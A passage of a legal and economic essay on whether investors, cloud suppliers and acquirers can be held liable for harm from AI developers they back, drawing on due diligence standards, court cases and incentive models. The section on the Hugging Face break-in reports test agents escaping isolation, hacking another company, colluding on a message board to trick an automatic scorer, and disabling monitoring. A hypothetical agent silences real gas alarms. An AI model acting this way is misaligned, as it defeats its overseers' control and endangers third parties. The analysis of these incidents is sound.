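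UNEP FI, a UN partnership with banks and insurers, says an investor can also contribute to harm through poor due diligence. Its example is a financial institution that funds a project despite what it "knew or should have known". Ruggie thought there was a continuum between contributing to harm and being linked to it. An investor's place on that continuum depends on how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it could or should have known about the harm, and what it did to reduce it.

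Suppose the fund's partner never opened the board papers that mentioned the four days of testing. The fund would not be liable for aiding and abetting under Florida's actual-knowledge rule. But its failure to read the papers would count against it under the UN standard, and paying for the launch would make its position worse.

A small stake in a company does not excuse an investor either. The UN human rights office has said that even a firm holding shares on someone else's behalf is directly linked to the company's harms, according to Linklaters' *Nominee shareholders responsible for human rights impacts of investees says UN*. But such a firm can do little except raise the problem with the shares' real owner.

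### The OECD's six steps

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has turned these principles into procedures for several industries. In January 2026, two of its committees approved a version for AI, the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026). It has six steps and is voluntary, as *What Companies Need to Know About the OECD's New Guidance* (Bradley, 2026) explains. The OECD recommends the guidance to companies that invest in AI as well as those that develop or use it.

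The medicine start-up's fund could apply the steps like this:

| Step | What the fund could do |
| --- | --- |
| Adopt policies and put someone in charge of them | Decide what safety evidence it needs before it looks at any deal |
| Identify and assess possible harm | Read the dosing test plan and the results |
| Stop, prevent or reduce the harm | Hold back money until the start-up repeats the tests |
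| Track whether this worked | Ask for new results whenever the model changes |
| Communicate | Publish how it checks AI companies |
| Help put things right | Contribute to compensation if it contributed to the injury |

The OECD's guidance is risk-based, so a fund should spend more time on a chatbot that recommends drug doses than on one that recommends restaurants. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, from a network of civil society groups, calls the guidance useful but says it fails to identify many of the risks AI poses to people and the environment. That is a problem for investors, who probably find it easier to set up a procedure than to work out which harms to look for.

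Countries that follow the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies have offices that hear complaints about those companies. These offices can mediate between a company and its critics, but can't order the company to pay damages.

### The EU directive after the cuts

The European Union came closer to making such checks compulsory. Its 2024 Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive required member states to make large companies look for human rights and environmental harm in their own operations and supply chains. A company that intentionally or negligently failed to prevent such harm would have owed compensation. Negligence would have covered some companies that did not know about the harm but should have.

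The EU then narrowed the directive through amendments that took effect on March 18, 2026 (Exten-Wright, 2026, *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*). According to the European Parliament, the directive now covers an EU company only if it has more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion. It covers a foreign company only if its turnover in the EU is above €1.5 billion. Even the old, lower thresholds covered fewer than 3,400 EU corporate groups, according to an analysis cited by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

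Very few venture firms are near that size. The 2024 text also left out investment funds themselves, and it required banks and insurers to check their suppliers but not the businesses they finance. The human rights group Amnesty International has pointed out that AI start-ups fall outside the directive too.

The amendments also removed the EU-wide rule on compensation, and the EU has no plan to review that decision, according to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026). Victims will have to rely on national law, as JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* explains. Where national law makes a company liable, it must allow full compensation, according to White & Case's *Simplified, not abandoned*. Regulators can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These rules do not apply to companies until July 2029.

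### What venture funds do in practice

In 2021 Amnesty surveyed 53 of the world's largest venture firms and start-up accelerators (programs that fund and advise new companies). It found only one whose human rights checks "potentially" met the UN standard, according to Vice's *Venture Capitalists Don't Care About Human Rights Abuses, Amnesty Report Shows*.

Two years later, Amnesty International and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre surveyed the ten largest venture funds investing in generative AI and the two largest accelerators. Amnesty's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty* (2023) reported that hardly any were taking steps to protect human rights. A UN working group has also found that most investors need to improve significantly.

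Amnesty campaigns on this subject, its second sample was only 12 firms, and some funds may have checked more than they told it. More importantly, a human rights policy is a poor measure of whether a fund checks safety. A fund could have an excellent policy on forced labor and never ask for a dosing test, or have no policy and employ an engineer who reads every result.

In November 2023 several dozen venture firms signed voluntary AI commitments written by Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit. They agreed to make reasonable efforts to consult the commitments before investing in AI start-ups, and to encourage those start-ups to test their products for safety. The commitments don't cover what a fund should do if a start-up refuses.

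A term sheet, the short document that sets out an investment's main terms, could be more specific. The fund backing the medicine start-up could ask for the dosing results before each launch, prompt notice of any injury, and the right to withhold its next payment if the start-up skips a test. These terms would be easy to write, but they would give the fund knowledge that a plaintiff could use against it.

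### What an investor can read before investing

An investor in one of the largest developers can learn a fair amount without special terms. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required these developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act adds a similar duty in January 2027. An investor can then ask whether the developer ran the tests it promised. The medicine start-up is too small for either law to cover.

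Incident reports are less useful to investors. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days in California, and will have to within 72 hours in New York. But California exempts the reports from its public records law, so an investor would have to ask the developer for them. California's SB 53 also defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

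Outside evaluators can provide more detail. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, including METR. The groups publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

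Developers also describe their own risks when they sell shares to the public. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing of October 26, 2026 were about risks. The company warned that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also said that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

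Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words on risk in Anthropic's filing, against 15,600 in Meta's. Length alone doesn't mean much, since the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400. Companies write these sections largely to protect themselves from shareholders who later claim they weren't warned. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to people other than investors, and wants AI companies to publish a second document about those.

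Someone who buys Anthropic shares after reading the filing knows that the company might fail to control its models, but not whether it skipped a particular test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Investors learned much more about OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In July the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had removed some of the safeguards it uses in public products to make the test realistic. The AI agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to KQED, Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

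OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the break-in a "warning shot". It admitted that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, but that the people who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant these observations were. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. On-call staff traced it to the agents' message board and decided not to stop the evaluation.

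OpenAI also let outsiders working for METR investigate at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026).

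The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment from OpenAI. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, which left out the missed warnings in May and June. Their agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes, which an investor deciding whether to put in more money would most want to know about.

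OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the hacking. This limits what an investor can learn from documents about released products. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover such a model. California's SB 53 may not have required a report either, because nobody appears to have been hurt.

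### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance, which means endangering the public at large. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of "knowingly developing advanced AI models" without adequate safeguards. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in an environment it could not secure. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

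Bonta wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That reply is partly fair, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during tests. But other companies' failures don't show that OpenAI was careful, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

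The suit does not name Microsoft or any other backer. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties the state has not identified. California could add a backer later, but in the complaint's introduction it blames only OpenAI's own decisions. Florida took a similar approach when it sued over ChatGPT in June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists five OpenAI companies and Altman as defendants.

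Investors could still lose money, even though they owe nothing themselves. California wants OpenAI to change how it works, pay penalties and give up profits from the practices the state calls unsafe. Any of these could reduce the value of investors' shares.

### Investing after August

On November 6, ten days before the lawsuit, investors reportedly wired $11 billion to OpenAI. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) says the sources did not name the investors. A week earlier, the likely investors included MGX, a fund backed by the United Arab Emirates, and the American firms Founders Fund, Coatue, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026).

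Everything in this table except the last item was public by the time the money moved:

| Date in 2026 | What became public |
| --- | --- |
| July 21 | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| August 4 | State attorneys general had written to OpenAI about the attack |
| August 26 | OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May and June |
| Early October | Agents working inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring |
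| November 16 | OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times, according to California |

A professional investor that paid on November 6 could hardly claim not to have heard about the break-in or the missed warnings, because the Iowa Attorney General (2026) had published the states' letter and the August reports were major news in the industry. A plaintiff would still need evidence that the decision-makers had read them. That evidence would probably be in the investor's own files, because a firm about to invest hundreds of millions of dollars normally writes a memo on the main risks.

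The investor could more plausibly say it did not know about the other losses of control, depending on what OpenAI told it privately. If it asked for a list of incidents and received one, it knew before the public did. If OpenAI refused, that was a warning sign. An investor that never asked might look careless after the August reports, but not asking is different from deliberately avoiding the answer.

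The investor's best argument would be that it thought OpenAI was fixing the problem. In August OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It also promised stricter isolation for its tests and much more monitoring. Money sent in November could not have contributed to the July attack, so a plaintiff would have to point to a later injury and show that the investor knew OpenAI was still testing models unsafely. The October disclosure about disabled monitoring weakens the investor's argument, though OpenAI could have told the investor privately that it had fixed that too.

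I​nvestors did commit less money than OpenAI had hoped for, but the reports blame falling AI stocks. They don't mention safety.

### Small stakes and hard questions

At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, $11 billion buys a little under 1% of OpenAI. Even the biggest investor in the round will therefore own too little to control the company, unlike H.I.G. at the South Bay clinics. An investor that small has most of its influence before it pays. Under the UN standard, investors without enough influence should look for more, for example by acting together. If five firms each refuse to invest without an incident list, they are much harder to ignore than one firm refusing alone.

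Investors struggle to act together when they are competing for the same deal. Bradley reports that companies invested over $580 billion in AI in 2025, more than twice the roughly $253 billion of the year before. In such a market, a popular start-up can take money from whoever asks the fewest questions. OpenAI was in a weaker position in the fall of 2026, when it cut its target for the round from $30 billion to about $20 billion. Investors could probably have asked for more safety information than usual, but nobody has reported whether they did.

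Most investors would struggle to judge this information even if they had it. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI to answer a fairly narrow question about what the agents did and why. A partner at a venture fund is unlikely to know whether a new test environment is secure, or whether 80 losses of control is a lot for a company that runs as many tests as OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of "Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity" Ahead of IPO* (2026) makes a similar point about Anthropic's future public shareholders, who will have far less access than a venture fund.

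Several investors considering the same developer could share the cost of one expert evaluator, who would look at the code and test results and give them all the same report. The developer would have to open its files only once, and no investor would lose the deal by being the only one to ask for a review. But the investors would have to agree on what to ask the evaluator. METR has been urging AI companies to log their agents' misbehavior and allow independent investigations of the worst cases, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. Investors could start by asking for such a log.

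## The cases compared: one set of facts under five standards

In each of these 14 disputes, someone tried to hold a backer, supplier, buyer or promoter responsible for another party's wrong. For claims that never reached a jury, the second column is based partly on the plaintiffs' allegations.

| Backer | What it knew | How it helped | Power to stop the harm | Standard | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
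| Social media platforms | ISIS used their services | Services open to everyone | Could close accounts | Knowing and substantial help | Platforms won |
| Gun makers | Some dealers supplied traffickers | Sold guns through dealers | Could drop dealers | Aiding a crime | Gun makers won |
| Cox | Which connections people used to infringe | Internet access | Could cut subscribers off | Intent | Cox won |
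| Cisco | China was persecuting Falun Gong | Custom surveillance system | Could refuse the work | The statutes allow no such claim | Cisco won |
| Frederic Bourke | Suspected bribes; witnesses said they told him | Invested and recruited others | Could withhold his own money | Knowledge or willful blindness, plus intent | Convicted |
| H.I.G. | The clinics lacked licensed supervisors | Owned the clinics | Board majority | Reckless disregard | Judge allowed a trial; settled |
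| FTX's celebrities | Red flags at most | Advertised FTX | Almost none | Actual knowledge | Celebrities won on aiding and abetting |
| Google (Character.AI) | Dangers of its own earlier model | Computing power, allegedly technology | Could end the cloud contract | Actual knowledge | Claim went ahead; settled |
| Microsoft (Musk's case) | OpenAI's history and restructuring plans | Money and computing power | Could withhold both | Actual knowledge | Judge allowed a trial; Musk had sued too late |
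| Salesforce | Public accusations against Backpage | Custom software | Could end the contract | Should have known | Claim went ahead |
| Epstein's banks | Warnings or suspicious payments in their files | Accounts and cash | Could close accounts | Knowledge or recklessness | Claims went ahead; settled |
| Cobalt buyers | The court did not need to decide | Bought through suppliers | Could stop buying | Should have known, plus participation | Buyers won |
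| Fleet Factors | Irrelevant | Lent money, sent agents to the site | Could direct its agents | Liability without fault | Liable |
| TransCanada | Should have seen the managers' breach | Pressed for a lower price | Could stop pressing | Actual knowledge | TransCanada won |

The factor that best tracks these results is how closely the backer worked with one particular wrongdoer. In seven of the disputes, the backer lost or failed to get the claim thrown out, and no appeals court later rescued it. All seven of those backers had close dealings with the wrongdoer. Among the seven winners, only Cisco and TransCanada clearly did. (The celebrities had contracts with FTX, but only to advertise it.)

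A close relationship helps a plaintiff because it gives the backer specific information and makes the backer's help look less like an ordinary service. Knowledge alone predicts the outcomes less well. Cox had notices about particular connections and won, while Google had only research on a different model and could not get the claim dismissed. The power to stop helping is also a poor predictor, since the platforms and Cox could have cut people off and still won.

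The legal standard can change who is liable even when the facts stay the same. TransCanada owed about $400 million when the test was what it should have known, but nothing after a higher court required actual knowledge.

These disputes aren't a random sample, and only Bourke's and Fleet's ended with a verdict or judgment against the backer. They are better evidence of which claims survive early challenges than of who would win at trial.

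### A developer with a public warning

Suppose a developer called Alder sells an AI agent that runs the heating and alarms in apartment buildings. Alder planned eight weeks of testing but stopped after two. The tests showed the agent silencing carbon monoxide alarms that it took for false ones, and Alder kept these results to itself. In a report published in May, a nonprofit said that two weeks was too short to show whether the agent would interfere with alarms. In October the agent silences a real alarm, and the gas poisons a family.

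Now consider three possible backers, each of which acted in June:

- **An investor** with one of Alder's five board seats. Its director read the report, called the alarms "a gamble" in an email, and paid for Alder to expand into another thousand buildings. She never asked for the test results.
- **A cloud supplier** that rents Alder ordinary servers. An account manager saw a headline about the report and renewed the contract.
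- **An acquirer** that bought the whole company. Its deal team wrote that the results were "almost certainly bad" and told its engineers not to open them until after closing.

Did each backer have the required state of mind about the defective agent?

| Standard | Investor | Cloud supplier | Acquirer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | No | No | No |
| Actual knowledge | Probably not | No | Arguable |
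| Willful blindness | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Reckless disregard | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Constructive knowledge | Yes | Possibly | Yes |

The investor meets the reckless disregard standard because its director saw the danger and paid anyway. She was not willfully blind, because she saw the danger as a gamble rather than a high probability and took no deliberate step to avoid learning the results. The acquirer's deal team meets both of those requirements for willful blindness. A jury might also infer from the instruction to the engineers that the team actually knew.

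Even if a careful account manager would have read the whole report, the cloud supplier could still argue that it only provided a standard service.

The table matters less for the acquirer, which sold the agent itself from June and might be strictly liable anyway.

Two small changes would expose the investor to an actual-knowledge claim. If the report had included Alder's test results, the director would have known about the defect. If a court instead defined the wrong as selling an agent without reasonable testing, she arguably already knew enough to meet the standard.

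Constructive knowledge depends on how much a careful backer would have checked. Most venture funds seem to check very little, but that might not excuse an investor who does the same. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 ruling against a tugboat that carried no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo at risk. The paper argues that voluntary AI standards similarly have some legal force already, because American courts consider what was reasonable and not only what was usual.

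### What a backer earns by not looking

Comparing the same costs and risks under each legal standard shows how the standard affects a backer's decision to investigate. Suppose a deal is worth $10 million to the backer, and investigating the developer beforehand costs $1 million. One developer in ten is unsafe, and an investigation catches 80% of the unsafe ones. If the backer finds danger, it declines the deal. If it funds an unsafe developer and is liable, it pays $200 million.

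It is easiest to picture 100 such deals, ten of them with unsafe developers.

**Actual knowledge.** A backer that never investigates earns $1,000 million, or $10 million a deal, and owes nothing. One that does investigate catches eight unsafe developers and invests in the other 92. It earns $920 million and spends $100 million on investigations, leaving $820 million, or $8.2 million a deal. It owes nothing for the two unsafe developers it missed, because it did not know about them.

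Under a constructive knowledge standard, a backer that never investigates developers still earns $1,000 million but owes $2,000 million for the ten unsafe ones, so it loses $10 million a deal. If a careful inquiry is a defense, as it is for buyers of polluted land, a backer that investigates still makes $8.2 million a deal.

**Strict liability.** A backer that never looks loses $10 million a deal under this standard too. A backer that looks must pay $400 million for the two unsafe developers it missed, which reduces its gain from $820 million to $420 million, or $4.2 million a deal.

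| Standard | Not looking | Looking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual knowledge | 10 | 8.2 |
| Constructive knowledge, with an inquiry defense | −10 | 8.2 |
| Strict liability | −10 | 4.2 |

*Average result per deal, in millions of dollars*

Under constructive knowledge, a backer that never investigated could argue that a reasonable investigation would have missed two of the ten. If the court agreed, the backer would owe $1,600 million and lose $6 million a deal, which is still much worse than if it had investigated.

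Under the actual-knowledge standard, investigating costs the backer $1.8 million a deal. Most of that is the investigation itself, so the backer would prefer not to investigate even if the developer could repair every fault for free. Without an investigation, eight more unsafe products reach the market for every 100 deals. If the harm from each product equals the liability figure, other people lose an average of $16 million a deal, compared with the $1.8 million the backer saves.

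### A worse investigation can pay better

If the investigation catches only 20% of unsafe developers, the backer finds two, misses eight and invests in 98. With an inquiry defense, it makes $980 million minus the $100 million for investigations, or $8.8 million a deal. This is more than it makes with the better investigation, because it turns down fewer profitable deals and the defense protects it from liability for the eight it missed.

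A serious weakness of an inquiry defense is that the backer wants an investigation that satisfies a court and finds as little as possible. The defense would therefore have to depend on the quality of the investigation.

Strict liability doesn't have this problem, because the eight missed developers would cost the backer $1.6 billion and turn its profit into a loss of $7.2 million per deal. But a backer with such a poor test would do better to stop investing in these developers, which would also end its funding for the 90 safe ones.

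### Why willful blindness needs a red flag

Before any warning, each developer has a 10% chance of being unsafe. That is far below a high probability, so a backer that doesn't look isn't willfully blind. It makes $10 million a deal if it doesn't look and $8.2 million if it does, the same as under the actual knowledge standard.

The backer then sees a red flag and believes there is a 70% chance that this developer is unsafe. This example assumes that a court would call 70% a high probability. If the backer tells the developer not to send its test results, it faces an average loss of $130 million (the $10 million profit minus 70% of $200 million). If it investigates, it has a 56% chance of finding danger and declining to invest, and a 44% chance of investing. It makes an average of $3.4 million after paying for the investigation, and it would not be liable for a danger it honestly missed.

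The willful blindness standard therefore gives a backer no reason to investigate until it strongly suspects a problem, and it gives the backer a reason to avoid learning of warning signs. For example, a fund that asks for short board papers before it suspects anything is not willfully blind.

Reckless disregard could apply sooner. If the fund's analysts estimate a 10% chance of danger, the fund is aware of the risk. A jury could reasonably find it unjustified to take that chance of $200 million in harm rather than spend $1 million on an investigation.

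### When looking helps the other side

So far the injured people have always been able to prove their case. In practice, the best evidence may be in the backer's own files. Arlen (1994) identified this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* for companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. Monitoring deters some crimes, but it also makes the rest easier to prove.

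*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives an example in which monitoring employees increases the fines a company can expect to pay. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities detect each violation with a probability of 1/5, so the company can expect to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2, so it can expect to pay one and a half fines. The company is worse off even before it pays for the monitoring. Raising the fine doesn't help, because both totals rise in proportion.

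The same thing can happen to an AI backer under strict liability. Suppose people injured by an unsafe product win every case with the backer's files, but only one in five without them. A backer that never investigates now owes $400 million on its 100 deals instead of $2,000 million, and makes $6 million a deal. A backer that investigates still makes $4.2 million a deal, so strict liability no longer gives it an incentive to investigate.

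One solution is to excuse companies that monitor properly. Arlen and Kraakman think this works better than strict liability at getting companies to monitor, investigate and report, provided courts can tell what proper monitoring is. But an excused company no longer pays for the harm it fails to prevent, so it may take on too much risky business. It also has less reason to prevent harm in ways a court wouldn't think to require, such as changing how it pays its staff.

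They therefore prefer a combination. A company pays a high penalty if it fails to monitor or report, and still pays a reduced one if it does both. In the 100 deals, suppose a backer owed $200 million for each unsafe developer if it never investigated and $50 million if it investigated carefully. If courts could always prove the harm, a careful backer would then earn more from the better investigation, making $7.2 million a deal with the 80% investigation and $4.8 million with the 20% one.

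Arlen and Kraakman want the reduced penalty to cover the full social cost of the harm, not a quarter of it. Their theory is also about companies and their employees. A fund with one board seat can't discipline a developer's engineers, so it would prevent less harm than an employer for the same amount of monitoring.

### Developers that find another backer

The arithmetic also assumed that an unsafe developer disappears when a backer walks away. It may simply find someone else.

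*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) used the term "gatekeeper liability" for liability imposed on people who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, typically accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998), explains that the gatekeeper's main tool is the power to withhold goods or services. Whether this works depends partly on the gatekeeper's expertise and assets. When the wrongdoing is intentional, it also depends largely on how easily the wrongdoer can get around honest gatekeepers.

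AI investors are probably the easiest to bypass, because a popular developer can replace them. Large cloud suppliers are harder to replace but see little of the testing, and a careless acquirer can outbid a careful one.

Making every backer liable would help, because if one investor refused, the next would have to check for danger too. But an unsafe developer needs only one investor to miss the danger. If it approaches five investors, and each independently has an 80% chance of catching the problem, there is a 67% chance that at least one will miss it. A shared evaluator would help only if all the investors had to accept its findings.

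### How full liability can cause more accidents

A backer that expects to pay for accidents will charge the developer more. *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford, 1995) models a lender and a company too poor to pay for the harm it causes, and finds that increasing the lender's liability can make accidents more frequent.

In a simple example, the owner of a small developer expects to keep $10 million if all goes well and nothing after a serious accident. Better tests would cost $0.8 million and reduce the chance of an accident by ten percentage points. That reduction is worth $1 million to her, so she pays for the tests.

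Now the law makes the owner's lender liable for accidents, and the lender demands an extra $4 million in repayments. It can collect this only if there is no accident, because an accident would leave the company with nothing. The owner then stands to lose only $6 million in an accident, so the tests are worth $0.6 million to her and she skips them. A venture fund could have the same effect by demanding a larger share of the company, since that also leaves the founders with less to lose.

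Pitchford found that partial lender liability works best in this model. A rule requiring owners to put up a minimum amount of their own money is equally efficient, but partial liability can give the victim more compensation.

The result depends on what the lender can observe. *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* modeled a bank with complete information about the company and found that full liability gave the bank the right incentives. A bank that could observe the tests could refuse to lend unless the owner ran them. Pitchford (2001), in a reply also called *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, accepted that the harmful effect is weaker when a creditor has strong bargaining power.

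The study of American factories after 1996 is also evidence for the opposite conclusion, because pollution rose when lenders faced *less* liability. But lenders had not been fully liable before 1996, so the study doesn't contradict Pitchford's case for partial liability.

Partial liability can still make a backer investigate. In the 100 deals, a backer under strict liability prefers to investigate once it owes more than $22.5 million for each unsafe developer, or about 11% of the $200 million in damages. If it owes a quarter of the damages, investigating yields $7.2 million a deal and not investigating yields $5 million. The share would have to be larger if injured people often failed to prove their case.

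*Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (Partnoy, 2001) proposed something similar for securities fraud. Accountants, investment banks and other gatekeepers would be strictly liable for the damages a company paid, even if they had done due diligence, but could limit their liability to a percentage they agreed to and disclosed. An AI version would need a minimum percentage, because a backer that expected little scrutiny from customers might choose 1%.

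### The investors' case against wider liability

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture firm that backed Character Technologies, argues in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* that the law should focus on people who use AI harmfully instead of on how companies develop it. The firm says it would not profit from an unsafe industry that collapses after a public backlash, because its funds last 10 to 20 years.

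The main economic argument from a16z is that heavy liability could create a "liability cartel" of rich incumbents, because a large company can survive years of lawsuits while a start-up may not even employ a lawyer. The firm also wants users to be presumed responsible for what they prompt a model to produce, unless the developer is clearly at fault.

The guide's argument about start-ups extends easily to investors, although the guide is about developers and users and doesn't discuss investors' own liability. An investor that might have to pay for a developer's mistakes would probably prefer a large company with an expensive safety team to a start-up with a good idea.

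The best reply is that many victims never used the product, and often no user did anything wrong. Nobody in Alder's building prompted the agent to silence an alarm. The family could probably still sue Alder under the guide, which accepts duties of care where a developer could have anticipated the harm and meaningfully contributed to it. However, Alder may not be able to pay.

Another a16z proposal, that each defendant pay only in proportion to its own fault, would make that worse. Suppose the family's damages are $50 million, and a jury finds Alder 80% at fault and its investor 20%. If Alder is bankrupt, the family would get $10 million from the investor. Under joint and several liability, where a victim can collect the whole amount from any defendant, the family could get all $50 million from the investor. But it is also hard to justify making an investor pay five times its share because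 it is the defendant with money.

The two sides could also agree on the guide's proposal that developers should not face more liability for trying to anticipate harmful uses. A similar rule for backers, like the one lenders got in 1996, would partly solve Arlen's problem.

### The tort scholars' case for it

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, can adapt to new technology without new rules from a regulator. Van der Merwe and colleagues also think it is harder for an industry to influence many courts in different states than to influence one agency. Companies may have to pay for harm even when they follow the regulations, so liability can encourage them to be safer than the regulations require.

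Van der Merwe and colleagues recognize, though, that a company has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it can pay. If Alder has $5 million, an accident that does $200 million of harm costs it no more than one that does $5 million. This is probably the strongest argument for making richer backers liable, although their paper discusses only developers and leaves cloud suppliers to future work. They would also choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one, partly because lawsuits are slow and most settle before a court makes new law.

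*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) objects more directly. Justifying gatekeeper liability requires showing that adding it to the liability of the company and its employees deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives. Tuch considers this difficult, if not impossible, to show to skeptical policymakers, and nobody has shown it for AI backers. Supporters can reply that direct liability is weakest when the developer is poor and its backers are rich, as with many start-ups.

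### Rewards, caps and compensation

Tuch was responding to a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels to require gatekeepers to report suspicions about their clients to a regulator. The proposal would protect gatekeepers from liability if they reported and kept acting in good faith. Because suspicion alone would trigger the duty, gatekeepers would find it harder to stay deliberately ignorant.

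It is hard to decide how far the protection should go. If it is narrow, the report becomes proof that the gatekeeper saw a red flag and should have investigated more thoroughly. But broad protection would let a gatekeeper send the report and stop looking. For example, Alder's investor could email a regulator about the two weeks of testing and then pay for the expansion anyway. Tuch still supports the proposal, and would also encourage gatekeepers working on the same deal to share what they know, since each may know too little to become suspicious alone.

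*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability, the stick, with two alternatives for harm caused by AI agents. The carrot is immunity for companies that accept measures such as outside audits. The net is a compensation scheme that pays victims quickly without deciding who was at fault.

Rewarding audits has the same weakness as an inquiry defense if a superficial audit earns full immunity. Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about documentation. They cite nuclear security research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. That makes sense for a company that managed its risks well, but Alder's records would mostly help the poisoned family.

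The nuclear industry also has a liability cap, which a16z wants lawmakers to consider for AI. American law limits liability for a nuclear accident to the maximum insurance available to the industry. As Kierans and colleagues point out, the cap doesn't limit the harm an accident can do, so victims or taxpayers would have to bear any losses above it.

A no-fault scheme would pay the family without anyone having to prove what the investor knew. But if every backer paid the same contribution and faced no other liability, a backer that didn't investigate would still earn $1.8 million more per deal than one that did. To remove that advantage, the scheme would have to charge backers that investigated properly at least $1.8 million less per deal.
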